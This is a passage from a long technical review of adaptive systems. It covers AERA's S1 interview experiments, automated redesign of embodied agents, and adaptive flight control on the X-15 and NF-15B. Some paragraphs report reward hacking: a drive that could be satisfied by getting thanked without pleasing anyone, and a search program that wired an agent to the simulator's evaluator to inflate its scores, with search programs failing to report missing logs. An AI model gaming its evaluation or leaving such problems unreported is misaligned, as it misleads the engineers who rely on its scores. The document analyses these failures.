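| Objects | 5 | 6 |
| Language | Fixed set of sentence fragments | 100 words, no grammar supplied |
| Observation | About 2.5 minutes, 17 turns | About 20 hours, 8,000 turns |
| Errors afterwards | 0 | 0 |

In the first experiment, S1 learned that it could ask the other person to move an object, and that it had to grab an object before moving it itself. It also learned to connect "there" with a pointing gesture and "it" with the object under discussion. In the second, it learned word order, suitable answers, and when to speak, look and point. The researchers also showed S1 interviews with a time limit, in which the interviewer cut off long answers near the end. When a person later answered the first questions unusually slowly, which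 S1 had never seen, it predicted that the interview would overrun, so it interrupted.

S1 learned far more than Askur, which learned only how long to wait. It learned the timing, the words and the gestures from the same small set of starting goals, using one general mechanism. This was impressive for 2013, because engineers usually put these functions in separate modules.

But the test was narrow, because the people S1 observed were two of its developers, and in the second experiment it then talked to one of them. Nivel and colleagues infer that its skills would carry over to other people, but they did not test this. They judged its performance by inspecting videos and by searching statistically for events that recur in the same order with similar timing. S1's question-and-answer patterns closely matched the human ones, although the people produced more complex patterns. The researchers did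 not train another learning system on the same data for comparison.

The absence of errors in the tests is also limited evidence, because each recording lasted only tens of minutes. The observed interviews had about 400 turns an hour, so half an hour at that pace contains 200 turns. If 200 independent turns contained no errors, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that the error rate was below about 1.5%.

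S1 also depended on hand-built parts. Its commercial speech recognizer made so many errors that the researchers filtered its output through the list of 100 permitted words. S1 could not have learned any other word, however often people used it. This dependence does not contradict the designers' theory, because they allowed for such special-purpose devices. AERA shifted some of the work from hand-written parts to learned ones, but it still relied on both.

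Later work has been mostly theoretical. OpenAERA's *Publications* page, the project's own list, runs to 2023 and includes papers on cause and effect, transferring knowledge between tasks, and systems that explain themselves. Its evaluation and demonstration section lists two papers from 2014 on learning language and communication, then work on evaluating general systems and a test platform from 2020. No later demonstration on the list clearly surpasses the interviews. Work on the hand-built approach also continued. ECHORD's *CoCoMaps* describes a project to expand ASIMO's Cognitive Map so that two robots could interact with two people.

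### Whether self-modelling makes a system predictable

Thórisson claims, counterintuitively, that a system that rewrites itself is easier to predict than one that stays as written. Muehlhauser raised the issue by asking whether general AI should be designed from the start to be safe and formally verifiable, as autopilot software is.

Thórisson answered that hand-written software is itself unpredictable, for two reasons. Its mistakes appear only in particular combinations of internal state and outside circumstances, and complex systems have far too many combinations to test. It also has no model of how it reaches its goals, so it cannot examine or improve its own methods. He did not propose to verify AERA, but its knowledge grows under fixed drives, in explicit logic that people can inspect, and the system can model itself. He compared understanding AERA in this way to knowing your grandmother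 well enough to predict that she would not rob a bank.

Muehlhauser asked Thórisson which premise people worried about advanced AI had got wrong. Thórisson said it was their assumption that future systems would be as fragile as present software. Muehlhauser doubted that they assumed this. He described their concern as, broadly, that a very capable system might pursue its goal competently and still do great harm because the goal left out something people value. When he asked whether Thórisson's points also answered that argument, Thórisson replied, "Yes, absolutely", and the interview ended without an explanation. Thórisson had said earlier that the discussion was highly speculative and that much work remained.

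Thórisson's case is most plausible where it concerns inspection, because a single AERA model is a readable rule, whereas a single number in a neural network usually means nothing by itself. But to predict the system's behaviour, engineers must work out what a vast number of rules will do together. After working with Loki, an earlier system of very small components used in a performance at a Paris theatre in 2005, Thórisson concluded that much work remained on how to debug and analyse such systems.

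The 2013 report is also hard to reconcile with Thórisson's claim in the interview that designers would be able to predict such systems in finer detail than present software. Nivel and colleagues wrote that AERA constantly changes the way it does things, even when it repeats the same task. They expected consistency only at a higher level, in whether it achieves its goals within its constraints. Such predictability would be useful, but it is not enough to guarantee a limit on how the system behaves while pursuing its goals, such as a minimum distance from people, unless the designers include that limit among the constraints and the system reliably obeys it.

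Protecting a drive from change also preserves any mistake in it. S1's goal was to please the interviewer, which its designers defined as getting a "thank you" or a new question. A more capable system might find ways to get thanked without pleasing anyone, much as OBELIX could get the reward for finding a box when it had found a wall.

The experiments provide no evidence on self-modelling because S1 did not use it to control its own operation, although the function existed and worked, according to the report. To test the claim, researchers could train two otherwise identical systems, one with self-modelling and one without, and ask engineers to predict how each would behave in new situations. Nobody appears to have done this. Safety evidence is scarce for self-improving AI in general. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) assigns only 60 papers to theory, limits and safety,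 its smallest group.

### What large neural networks changed

In the interview, Muehlhauser also described a rival view, that researchers could reach general intelligence by an unforeseen path if they kept extending techniques such as deep learning. Thórisson thought a search without a guiding theory would take far too long. He compared AI researchers' confidence in steady progress to a cartoon in which cows practise pole vaulting and expect to be ready for the moon soon.

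Large neural networks have since learned to hold conversations, interpret images, write programs and prove theorems, without AERA's method and without small, readable internal parts. This is strong evidence against Thórisson's hypothesis that only the constructivist approach had a chance of producing general abilities. But it supports another part of his argument, because the networks' breadth came from training that reached across the entire network, not from engineers writing a module for each ability.

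Thórisson has kept to his position. Thórisson and Minsky (2022), in *The Future of AI Research*, still called for a new kind of system, and Computer Weekly reports his prediction that other methods will replace neural networks over the next three decades. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* describes a theoretical result that language models trained on their own output cannot improve without limit unless they keep receiving outside information or gain a way to build symbolic models. This partly supports him, since AERA's models are symbolic in this sense. But the result concerns only unlimited improvement, and a system can become very capable without improving indefinitely.

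Engineers also often place neural networks inside hand-built systems, such as agents based on language models. The connections around the network stay as the engineers built them, so Thórisson's 2009 argument applies almost unchanged to that outer architecture.

### Automating the design of the architecture

In *Automating the Design of Embodied Agent Architectures*, Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2026) let software redesign such architectures, starting with four published agents that perceive and act in simulated environments. MapGPT and SmartWay follow directions through buildings, ExploreEQA explores a building to answer questions about it, and VoxPoser controls a robot arm.

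Zhou and colleagues represented each agent as a graph of modules and connections. A search program proposed a change, and a coding agent, which is a language model that can read files and run programs, edited the graph or the code inside its modules. Software checked that connected modules had compatible data types. The simulator then ran the new version and recorded its success rate, and the search program used the results to choose its next change. The researchers compared three search programs. ADAS kept an archive of all its attempts, and AFlow tended to start from high-scoring versions. KDLoop, their own design, recorded which ideas had worked or failed and which kinds of change it had tried.

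This undermines part of the 2009 argument. Thórisson had said that self-building systems would need small, simple components, because understanding large ones takes too much intelligence. By 2026 language models could read and edit code written for people. The fixed data types that he saw as an obstacle also helped, since they let the software reject unworkable connections before running a computationally intensive simulation. However, Thórisson wanted systems that construct themselves. Here an outside program modified a human design during development, and the finished agent did not reorganize itself in use.

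To check the gains, the researchers ran the best version from each search on episodes not used in that search. They held out no VoxPoser episodes because those were nearly identical.

| Agent and its original success rate | ADAS | AFlow | KDLoop |
|---|---|---|---|
| MapGPT, 39.4% | +5.1 points | +6.6 | +5.6 |
| ExploreEQA, 44.3% | No better version found | +4.0, uncertain | +3.3, uncertain |
| SmartWay, 27.7% | −9.0 | Excluded | +0.3, uncertain |
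| VoxPoser, 9.0% (search episodes only) | +3.5 | +3.2 | No new version |

Only MapGPT improved clearly on new episodes. Most of the gain from AFlow and KDLoop came from making the agent tolerate small errors in elevation, an idea they found independently. AFlow's version of this change added 5.2 points by itself. Another change in the same package, a set of tags on the agent's history, lowered the score by 3.6 points when tested alone. AFlow had kept both because the package as a whole scored well.

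ADAS's version of SmartWay gained 4 points on the episodes used in the search but lost 9 on new ones. A step that took a vote among three samples caused most of the loss. Scores also varied considerably by chance. One SmartWay design succeeded in 43%, 32% and 41% of episodes on three runs of the same set, so a program that tries many versions and keeps the one with the highest score will sometimes keep one that was just lucky.

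The researchers also tried some of the changes on two real robots, a four-legged Unitree Go2 and a wheeled Hello Robot Stretch 3. KDLoop's change for elevation errors raised MapGPT's successes from 18 to 24 out of 48, but chance could easily produce a difference this large. Two changes to ExploreEQA brought no improvement, with 19 and 20 successes against the original's 20.

The excluded version of SmartWay had seemed to be AFlow's best result for that agent, raising success on the search episodes from 29.7% to 38.7%. But AFlow had connected the agent to the simulator's evaluator, which scores each attempt, so the agent was receiving its true distance from the goal. A robot in a real building would not have this signal. The data type check did not prevent this because the distance was a valid number. New simulated episodes would probably not have exposed the problem either, since the same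 evaluator would have supplied the distance.

Zhou and colleagues recommend that search programs check whether a new version uses only information that will be available in real use. Another of their tests suggests that engineers should not rely on the search program alone for this check. When they deliberately removed some of VoxPoser's internal logs, two of the three search programs, ADAS and AFlow, never reported the missing logs, and the third, KDLoop, reported them only late in its search. Engineers could prevent this particular leak more directly by keeping the evaluator's data out of reach of any code that the search program can edit.

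## Adaptive flight control on the X-15 and the F-15

The search programs that Zhou and colleagues tested could rewrite almost any part of an agent. Half a century earlier, aircraft engineers began by letting a controller adjust only one number for each axis of rotation during flight. This is adaptive control, in which the controller adjusts some of its parameters during operation and the rest of the design stays fixed.

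The X-15, an American rocket plane that flew from 1959 to 1968, was a severe early test of adaptive control. The third of the programme's three aircraft, the X-15-3, carried an adaptive controller called the MH-96. The aircraft performed well on dozens of flights before it crashed in 1967, killing the pilot. Engineers still disagree about how much the adaptation contributed to the crash.

### A controller that searched for the edge of stability

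A B-52 bomber released the X-15 at about 45,000 feet. Its rocket could take it above 350,000 feet, where the tail surfaces have almost no air to push against, and within minutes it was back in thick air at several times the speed of sound. A tail movement that had little effect at the top of the flight could turn the aircraft violently on the way down. Engineers usually handle this with gain scheduling. The gain is the number by which a controller multiplies an error to set how far a control surface moves, and the schedule sets the gain from measured airspeed and altitude. To write the schedule, engineers need to know the aircraft's aerodynamics accurately in advance.

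The MH-96 did not use a schedule. According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), the position of the pilot's stick set a desired rate of rotation. A reference model, a short calculation of how an ideal aircraft would respond, then smoothed that rate. In pitch (nose up or down), the model had a time constant of half a second, so if the pilot asked for 10 degrees per second, the model reached 6.3 after half a second and 8.6 after one second. The controller compared the model's rate with the real one, multiplied the difference by the gain, and moved the tail surfaces accordingly.

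A high gain makes the aircraft follow the model closely. But every part of the loop takes time to respond, so if the gain is too high, each correction arrives late and too strong, and the aircraft or its control surfaces begin to oscillate. The gain at which this starts is the critical gain. The MH-96 was designed to stay close to it. Its gain changer raised the gain until a small oscillation appeared, and lowered it when the oscillation exceeded a preset size.

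Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, write the rule as

*y* = |*G*(*δ*)| − *k*

where *δ* is the controller's output, *G* is a filter that keeps only the frequencies at which instability was likely to appear, and *k* is the largest acceptable oscillation. When *y* is positive the gain falls, and when *y* is negative it rises.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that oscillation begins when the gain multiplied by the tail's effectiveness reaches 12. At high altitude, where the effectiveness is 3, the gain settles near 4. At lower altitude, the effectiveness rises to 30, oscillation appears, and the gain drops to 0.4. The controller doesn't need either effectiveness value and stores only the current gain, so this is about the simplest form of adaptation.

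### What pilots liked, and how the gain changer went wrong

The MH-96, the adaptive controller on the X-15-3, flew 65 times, and pilots liked it best where conditions changed fastest. They rated it about equal to the fixed-gain controllers on the other two X-15s in fairly dense air, but it was clearly better during re-entry. Its high gain damped the aircraft's wobble before the air thickened, whereas with fixed gains the wobble often lasted into the period when it was hardest to correct by hand. One pilot called the X-15-3 vastly superior in re-entry and outside the atmosphere.

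Adaptation deserves only part of the credit. The same pilot attributed the good handling outside the atmosphere to automatic attitude holding, rate commands from the stick, and a well-designed side stick. A controller with scheduled gains could have had all three. NASA traced most of the aircraft's unusual handling to the rate commands. For instance, pilots normally pull back on the stick as an aircraft slows to land, but in the X-15-3 they had to push it forward.

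The controller also hid information. It automatically cancelled the slight change in attitude that follows when a pilot lowers the landing gear or flaps, which made pilots uneasy because they had used that change to confirm that the lever had worked. Like the undeclared consumers that Sculley and colleagues found in software, they relied on a signal that nobody had listed as an output. The controller could also hide hardware faults, because if one of the two channels for an axis failed, the other raised its gain to compensate. Technicians found eight failed components that had not affected performance in flight.

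The gain changer's main weakness was that it measured stability only indirectly, by the amount of oscillation, and this measure could be wrong in either direction. Turbulence, electrical noise and sharp stick movements all resembled oscillation, so they drove the gain down when the pilot needed it. On one flight, electrical noise degraded the system so badly that the pilot switched to manual control of the small rockets that steered the aircraft in thin air.

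Slack in the mechanical linkages had the opposite effect. It absorbed small signals before they reached the control surfaces, so no oscillation appeared and the gain kept rising. When a larger disturbance took up the slack, the gain was already above critical. The problem was most serious during re-entry, when the gain could stay at its maximum while the tail surfaces rapidly became more effective.

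The system also used the gain to decide when to turn on the steering rockets, since a high gain usually meant thin air. In ground simulations, a sharp stick movement could lower the gain enough to turn the rockets off for a moment. Engineers added a filter so that large, slow stick movements had less effect on the gain, and changed the switching rule to tolerate brief dips. The parcel robot's braking threshold failed in a similar way after its detector was retrained.

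The most dangerous problem arose because the tail surfaces could move no faster than 26 degrees per second. The X-15 used the same surfaces for pitch and roll. On two flights, a pitch command took up all the available movement, and the pilot briefly could not control roll. The signals were large enough to saturate the electronics, so the gain changer could not detect the oscillation and raised the gain when it should have lowered it. Once the surfaces were moving at their maximum speed, the oscillation sustained itself.

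### The flight of November 15, 1967

Major Michael Adams was flying the X-15-3 to about 250,000 feet with a full programme of experiments. One of them, in a pod on the right wingtip, had a motor-driven probe that nobody had operated on a high-altitude flight. Managers had not required the equipment to be tested in flight-like conditions because they did not class it as flight-critical. In *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, Barshi, Statler and Orr reconstruct what followed.

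| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:30:07 | The B-52 releases the X-15-3, and Adams ignites the rocket. |
| 10:31:07 | At about 90,000 feet, the probe's motor begins arcing. Electrical noise disturbs the aircraft's systems for nearly three minutes. |
| 10:31:28 | Adams reports warning lights for the flight computer and instruments. |
| 10:31:40 | He begins a planned rocking of the wings, which goes too far. The nose starts drifting slowly to the right. |
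| 10:32:28 | He reports that the pitch and roll dampers have disengaged. |
| 10:33:05 | He takes direct control of the steering rockets with the left-hand stick. |
| 10:33:53 | The electrical disturbance ends. |
| 10:34:01 | Adams reports a spin. |
| 10:34:30 | After three turns, the aircraft leaves the spin in an inverted dive. |
| 10:34:37 | The MH-96 begins to oscillate, driving the control surfaces to their limits at full speed. |
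| 10:34:54 | The aircraft starts to break up. |

Adams probably also misread his main attitude instrument. It had two modes, and he had switched it to the less familiar one for a precision task. When he took the left-hand stick, he made corrections that suited the other mode, so they did not bring the nose back. He was supposed to turn off the MH-96 when he changed sticks, but the evidence indicates that he forgot.

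Ground controllers had several signs of trouble. The data from the aircraft became erratic as soon as the arcing began, its altitude and speed readings disagreed with radar, and one controller noticed that the controls were moving more than usual. Yet the flight controller kept telling Adams that he was doing well, and two seconds after Adams reported the spin, was still giving him instructions about an experiment and a camera. Barshi and colleagues conclude that Adams would very likely have survived if ground controllers had aborted the mission at the first clear signs of malfunction.

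### Three explanations of the crash

Dydek and colleagues blamed the adaptive design. They simulated the aircraft with its MH-96 controller and, 80 seconds into the flight, cut the effectiveness of the right tail surface by 80%. The simulated aircraft drifted about 15 degrees off its heading, left its planned path near the top of the climb, and went into a spinning dive while the controller's gain oscillated. They concluded that the MH-96, despite its adjustable gain, could not compensate for such a large change in the aircraft.

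This simulation shows that one particular fault could have produced much of what happened, but not that the fault occurred. The real disturbance was electrical noise, which ended eight seconds before Adams reported the spin, whereas the simulated loss was permanent and affected one side. An automatic controller replaced the pilot, so the simulation could not include a misread instrument. It also did not reproduce the excessive rocking of the wings or the recovery from the spin. Dydek and colleagues limited how far the simulated surfaces could move, but they describe no limit on their speed, although the real surfaces' maximum speed was central to the final oscillation.

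Dydek and colleagues believed that no recorded flight data had survived, and worked from the radio transcript. NASA's later reviewers had telemetry, including the MH-96's gains. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) examines how the crew and the automatic systems interacted. Its companion paper, *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014), uses reconstructed flight data and a simulation of the controller, and stresses that the electrical, control and instrument failures also affected the pilot's decisions.

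On this second reading, the crash had several causes. Barshi and colleagues name the untested experiment as the underlying cause, and the immediate cause as the lack of any warning to Adams, from the aircraft or anyone on the ground, that his controls and instruments might be unreliable. They list the MH-96's design as a contributing factor because the system was known to oscillate near maximum gain and a fault in it could interfere with the pilot's own control. They also hold that the final oscillation produced the forces that destroyed the aircraft, and that turning off the MH-96 would probably have prevented it.

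The simulation behind this account can test whether the recorded gains and motions would produce the oscillation in the records, but not what Adams saw or believed. The claims about his misreading of the instrument rest on matching his actions to the actions each mode would have required, which is suggestive but not conclusive evidence.

In a 2017 analysis, the engineer Jeb Orr went further than the 2014 review. He concluded that adaptation was not a cause of the accident and blamed filters that engineers had designed by hand. Orr had been the review's technical lead, according to a lecture notice from the aerospace control committee ACGSC, so his analysis does not independently confirm the review.

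NASA's 1971 report gives some support to the idea that the filters mattered. Late in development, engineers found that the controller could make the tail vibrate, so they added a filter to block signals at that frequency. The filter also delayed other signals, which led to oscillations. The engineers compromised by weakening the filter and lowering the whole range of permitted gains. So a fixed, hand-designed part had made the loop easier to destabilize, regardless of what the gain changer did.

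But the same report describes a gain changer that wrongly raised the gain above critical because its signals were saturated, and it says the saturation problem recurred on the last flight, just after the spin. To rule out the adaptation as a contributor, an analysis would have to show that the oscillation would have happened even with a sensible fixed gain. Separating the filters from the adaptation also seems artificial, because a controller that always operates near the edge of stability can tolerate little unexpected delay from a filter. The adaptation certainly did not begin the accident. The evidence is fairly strong that the MH-96 as a whole produced the final oscillation, but weaker on how much the adjustable gain contributed.

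### A redesign with a stability proof

*Verification and Validation of Adaptive and Intelligent Systems with Flight Test Results* (Burken and Larson, 2009) reports that the crash led to a decline in research on adaptive control. When the field recovered, its theorists concentrated on proving that the adjustments could not make the system unstable, a proof the MH-96 had lacked. The usual tool is a Lyapunov function, a single number that measures how far a system is from where it should be. If the number can never increase, the system can never move beyond a certain distance from that state.

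A case with one variable shows how this works. Let *x* be a rate of rotation that changes according to

d*x*/d*t* = *ax* + *u*

where *u* is the control and *a* is an unknown constant. The reference model is d*x*ₘ/d*t* = −*x*ₘ + *r*, where *r* is the pilot's request. The controller uses *u* = *r* − *θx*, with an adjustable parameter *θ*. If *θ* equals *a* + 1, the aircraft behaves exactly like the model, but the controller does not know *a*. Write *e* for the tracking error *x* − *x*ₘ, and *φ* for the difference between *θ* and its ideal value. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

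d*e*/d*t* = −*e* − *φx*

Now choose the Lyapunov function

*V* = *e*²/2 + *φ*²/(2*γ*)

where *γ* is a positive learning rate. It combines the tracking error with the error in the parameter. Its rate of change is

d*V*/d*t* = −*e*² + *φ*[(d*θ*/d*t*)/*γ* − *ex*]

The designer doesn't know *φ* but can choose how *θ* changes. Setting d*θ*/d*t* = *γex* makes the bracket zero and leaves d*V*/d*t* = −*e*², which is never positive. So *V* cannot grow, and both errors stay bounded. If the pilot's requests also stay bounded, the tracking error shrinks to zero. The parameter may never reach its ideal value, because adjustment stops once the tracking error is zero.

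The proof also gives a limit on the error, though not always a useful one. Suppose *a* = 2, so that the ideal *θ* is 3, and the controller starts with *θ* = 0 and no tracking error. The error can then never exceed 3 with *γ* = 1, or 1 with *γ* = 9. Faster learning is therefore safer in theory, but on an aircraft it can excite vibrations and worsen the effects of delays, both of which the equations leave out. An engineer who does not know *a* must also assume a range for it to calculate the limit.

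Dydek and colleagues applied this method to the X-15. Their design has three parts:

- The baseline controller uses gains calculated in advance for 10 points along the planned flight. The calculation balances tracking errors against control effort, and the controller also corrects errors that build up over time.
- The reference model describes how the undamaged aircraft would behave under the baseline controller. After a fault, the aim is to restore that behaviour.
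- The adaptive controller adds its own command, a weighted sum of the measured motions plus a constant, and keeps adjusting the weights.

They describe the aircraft near each of the 10 points by

d*x*/d*t* = *Ax* + *B*Λ*u* + *d*

Here *x* now stands for several quantities, including the angles at which the aircraft meets the air and its three rates of rotation. *A* and *B* describe the undamaged aircraft, and *d* is a constant disturbance. Λ is the unknown fraction of control effectiveness that remains, and *u* is the command after the surfaces have reached any limit on their travel. The law for adjusting the weights *θ* is

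d*θ*/d*t* = −Γ*ωe*ᵤᵀ*PB* sign(Λ) − (a term that acts only when *θ* grows too large)

It has the same structure as the simple rule. Γ holds the learning rates, *ω* the measured motions and a constant 1, and *P* is a matrix that makes the unknown terms cancel in the proof. The new term is *e*ᵤ, the tracking error minus the part caused by control surfaces reaching the end of their travel. Without this correction, the controller would keep strengthening its commands even when the surfaces could move no further.

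In the simulation where the model of the MH-96 had failed, the new controller completed the flight almost as well as it did without the fault, though the aircraft's control surfaces were at or near their limits for long periods. Dydek and colleagues say that all of the nearly 200 X-15 flights would have ended safely with such a controller.

That goes well beyond their evidence. The proof depends on the linear equations, which hold only near the planned path. It also assumes the designer knows how far the surfaces can travel and in which direction each one acts. *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, 2010) describes the controller as accommodating limits on how far the surfaces move. This does not cover the limit on how fast they move, which sustained the final oscillation. The controller also needs measurements of the angles at which the aircraft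 meets the air, and NASA said these were unreliable at high altitude.

The simulated fault was a loss of effectiveness on one surface, which is the kind of change that Λ represents. The design might do much worse against nearly three minutes of electrical noise, and no controller would have corrected a misread instrument. The first paper does not include a run with the baseline controller alone, and the new design had more measurements than the MH-96, so the simulation does not show how much of the improvement came from adaptation.

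### A neural network added to an F-15

In the 2000s, NASA tested a more ambitious adaptive controller on the NF-15B, a heavily modified F-15 fighter with two extra surfaces, called canards, ahead of its wings. The controller was meant to help pilots keep control after damage to the aircraft. *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, by Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, describes a system in which a neural network adjusted a conventional controller's commands in flight.

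As on the X-15-3, the pilot's stick movements went through a reference model. The conventional controller then used dynamic inversion. A simplified model of the aircraft predicted the acceleration that a given surface movement would cause, and the controller solved the model's equations backwards to find the movement that would produce the desired acceleration. A feedback loop corrected the remaining errors. Damage would make the simplified model wrong, and the neural network was meant to correct errors too large for the feedback loop.

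The network was tiny by present standards. For each axis it multiplied a few inputs, such as the pilot's command and the rotation rates, by adjustable weights and added the results. Some of the weights fed roll information into pitch or the reverse, so that the network could counteract damage that made the aircraft roll whenever the pilot tried to pitch. Each weight *W* changed according to

d*W*/d*t* = −*G*(*UB* + *L*|*U*|*W*)

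where *U* is the error signal, *B* is the input for that weight, and *G* is the learning rate. The first term in the brackets resembles the rule from the Lyapunov example, error multiplied by input. The second pulls the weight back towards zero. With a constant error and an input of 1, the two terms balance when the weight reaches a size of 1/*L*, so even an error that never goes away cannot make the weight grow forever.

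The network did not learn from errors within a set range, called the dead zone. To set the range, engineers flew a simulated, undamaged aircraft through fairly aggressive manoeuvres, measured the errors, and added 20%. They also capped the size of each weight.

### Limits on the network's commands

Published accounts differ on whether the controller was proved stable, and a proof might have made further protection less important. Larson, Burken and colleagues (2009) say in *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test* that a Lyapunov proof guaranteed bounds on the tracking error and the weights. Burken and Larson reported the same year that the project had tried to verify stability by Lyapunov methods, but that the result was "not conclusive". The accounts probably differ because the proof covered an idealized design, while the aircraft had dead zones, limits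 on the weights and control surfaces with limited speed.

The team therefore made safety depend on limiting what the network could do, whatever it learned. The network ran on a single research computer, which the engineers assumed could fail at any moment and send an extreme command. The limits ran on the aircraft's main flight computers, which had four parallel channels. The pilots demanded that disconnecting the network never change their acceleration by more than 2 g vertically or 0.5 g sideways, where 1 g is the acceleration due to gravity.

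The first monitor disconnected the network if the aircraft's speed, altitude, angle, rotation or acceleration left a permitted range. In simulation, this was too slow. When the engineers injected an extreme pitch command, the monitor reacted at 6 g, but the aircraft's momentum carried it to about 10.5 g. An extreme roll command never triggered the monitor.

The second monitor, which they called a floating limiter, watched the network's commands instead. It kept a moving window around the current command:

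1. Inside the window, the command could change as fast as the network liked.
2. The window slowly re-centred itself on the command, so the network could still build up the large, steady correction that a damaged aircraft needs.
3. If the command reached the edge of the window, the limiter held it to the window's slow drift, told the network to stop learning, and started a timer.
4. If the command stayed at the edge for a tenth of a second in pitch, or a quarter of a second in roll or yaw, the limiter disconnected the network.

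The network's pitch commands were angular accelerations, with an outer limit of 300 degrees per second squared. From the centre of the window, a faulty command could jump by at most 52 degrees per second squared before reaching the edge. With the floating limiter, the extreme pitch command produced about 2.3 g instead of 10.5 g. After a disconnection, the system faded to the conventional control laws over one second, a simple case of switching to a fallback controller.

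The engineers also simulated extreme commands at half-second intervals throughout each planned manoeuvre. They generally flew only the manoeuvres in which the predicted forces stayed below 80% of what the structure was designed to carry. The floating limiter disconnected the network 14 times during the project. *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System*, by Bomben, Smolka and colleagues, reports that the limiter did not interfere with normal flying, although aggressive flying sometimes set it off.

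This approach has a great advantage over a proof about learning, because engineers do not have to predict what the network will learn. They still need accurate models of the aircraft and its structure, working flight computers, and a conventional controller that can recover the aircraft from whatever state the network leaves it in. The last condition was easy to meet in these tests because the damage was simulated, so disconnecting the network returned the pilot to an undamaged aircraft. After real damage, the conventional controller would have to fly the same damaged aircraft that the network had trouble controlling.

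The tests had another advantage over a real emergency. The network received no information about the type of failure, but engineers had tuned the floating limiter for each failure they planned to simulate. They adjusted how fast its window drifted, with tight limits before the failure and looser ones afterwards. They could not tune it in advance for unexpected damage.

### Tests with a frozen tail surface

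In the first kind of test, the engineers froze the left half of the horizontal tail either at its normal position or 2 or 4 degrees away from it. The F-15, like the X-15, uses its tail for both pitch and roll. With one half frozen, a pitch command produced half the usual pitching force and a strong unwanted roll.

Two test pilots flew in formation with another aircraft and rated how easily they could hold a precise position. They used the Cooper-Harper scale, which runs from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). Ratings below 4 are satisfactory. Both pilots gave the undamaged aircraft a 2.

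| Left tail surface | Pilot A, network off | Pilot A, network on | Pilot B, network off | Pilot B, network on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen at normal position | 5 at first, later 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| Frozen 2° away | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| Frozen 4° away | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 in pitch, 4 in roll |

The network sometimes helped. With the tail 2 degrees out, pilot A said that the aircraft felt less sluggish and that the unwanted roll had gone, though the flight data showed that the roll had fallen by about 30%. For pilot B, however, the network caused a pilot-induced oscillation in roll in two of the three cases. In such an oscillation, the pilot's corrections arrive out of step with the aircraft and make the motion worse.

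The results were also mixed when the pilots aimed a gunsight at a turning aircraft. With the tail frozen at its normal position, the network improved pilot A's rating from 5 to 3 for moving the sight onto the target. With the tail 2 degrees from that position, the network worsened pilot B's ratings for holding the sight on the target from 2.5 in pitch and 3 in roll to 6 in both.

Bosworth and Williams-Hayes traced the roll oscillation to individual weights by copying the weights recorded in flight into a simpler model of the aircraft and changing them one at a time. Most of the problem came from a weight that fed roll information into pitch. This weight reduced the unwanted pitching when the pilot moved the stick sideways, but it also distorted the response in roll. A second weight could have corrected the distortion if it had moved from −0.15 to −0.5, which was within its permitted range.

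That second weight hardly changed, because the roll errors stayed inside its dead zone even while the aircraft oscillated. The engineers had added the dead zone to stop the network from reacting to small errors, but here it allowed one part of the network to adapt while preventing another from compensating. A smaller dead zone might have stopped this oscillation, but it would also have made the network more sensitive to errors that did not matter. The limits on commands and forces that protected the aircraft's structure did not stop the oscillation either, because it was mild and stayed well within them.

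The pilots were adapting as well. Pilot A's rating of the aircraft with the frozen tail improved from 5 to 3 on a later flight, with no help from the network. The pilots had learned to move the stick diagonally to cancel the roll, often without noticing. This changed the signals the network was learning from, so pilot and network were adjusting to each other through the aircraft, much as Genghis's leg behaviours had done through its body.

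The ratings are hard to interpret because the pilots flew each failure first with the network off and then with it on, so practice could account for some of the improvements. Practice is a less likely explanation for ratings that got worse. Two pilots and one or two flights per condition are also too few to show how often the network would help. Bomben and colleagues suggested bringing in guest pilots who had not grown used to the smaller failures.

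Bomben and colleagues also found that the conventional controller added to the unwanted roll and yaw when one side of the tail stopped working, because its simplified model assumed a symmetrical aircraft. Before the flights, the engineers had to replace its yaw control with a simpler design. They also had to tune the whole system heavily in the simulator, which, as they acknowledged, contradicts the promise that an adaptive system will cope with failures nobody foresaw.

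### Tests with a destabilized aircraft

In the second kind of test, the engineers made the aircraft less stable in pitch. The canards normally move with the angle of the oncoming air to help keep the aircraft steady, but the engineers multiplied this response by a negative number so that the canards moved the wrong way. At a multiplier of −0.5, pilot A found that the network improved handling in both tasks. Pilot B found that it improved precise formation flying but worsened roll handling in the gunsight task, even though the failure was in pitch.

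Bosworth's *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* covers later flights. Its main measure is the stability margin, which is how much change the control loop could tolerate before becoming unstable. One margin is the fraction of its gain that the loop could lose, and the other is the extra delay it could absorb, expressed in degrees of an oscillation's 360-degree cycle.

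| Canard multiplier | Tolerable loss of gain, network off | Network on | Tolerable delay, network off | Network on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 46% | 52% | 47° | 47° |
| −1.0 | 30% | 53% | 41° | 47° |
| −1.25 | 25% | 41% | 28° | 41° |
| −1.5 | 18% | 44% | 17° | 46° |
| −1.75 | 7% | Not flown | 12° | Not flown |

The margin measurements are the best evidence for adaptation in either aircraft. The margins shrank steadily as the failure became more severe without the network, but stayed much larger with it. The benefit was greatest for the worst failure on which the engineers compared the two. The measurements came from the aircraft's motion, so they depended less on a pilot's opinion than the handling ratings did. But the calculation treats the network's weights as constant, at their average value during a test manoeuvre, although they were still changing.

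With the larger failures, the weights never clearly settled. In one test at a multiplier of −1.5, the pilot moved the stick back and forth at increasing frequency, then repeated the manoeuvre without resetting the network. The weights continued to change, and one reached its limit. The aircraft followed the reference model more closely, but only because the network had raised the gain, which reduced the stability margin at high frequencies. Bosworth warned that further increases could eventually excite vibrations in the aircraft's structure. The high-frequency part of the manoeuvre would not occur in normal flight, although gusts or a sudden swerve to avoid a collision might have a similar effect.

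The network kept raising the gain because its learning rule reduced tracking error and contained no measure of stability. The MH-96 had lowered its gain when it detected oscillation, but the F-15's network would respond to a loss of stability only after oscillation had made the tracking error large. Bosworth proposed including a measured stability margin in the learning rule and reducing the performance that the reference model required of a damaged aircraft, so that the network would be less likely to keep raising the gain.

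## Planetary rovers that recheck their plans after learning

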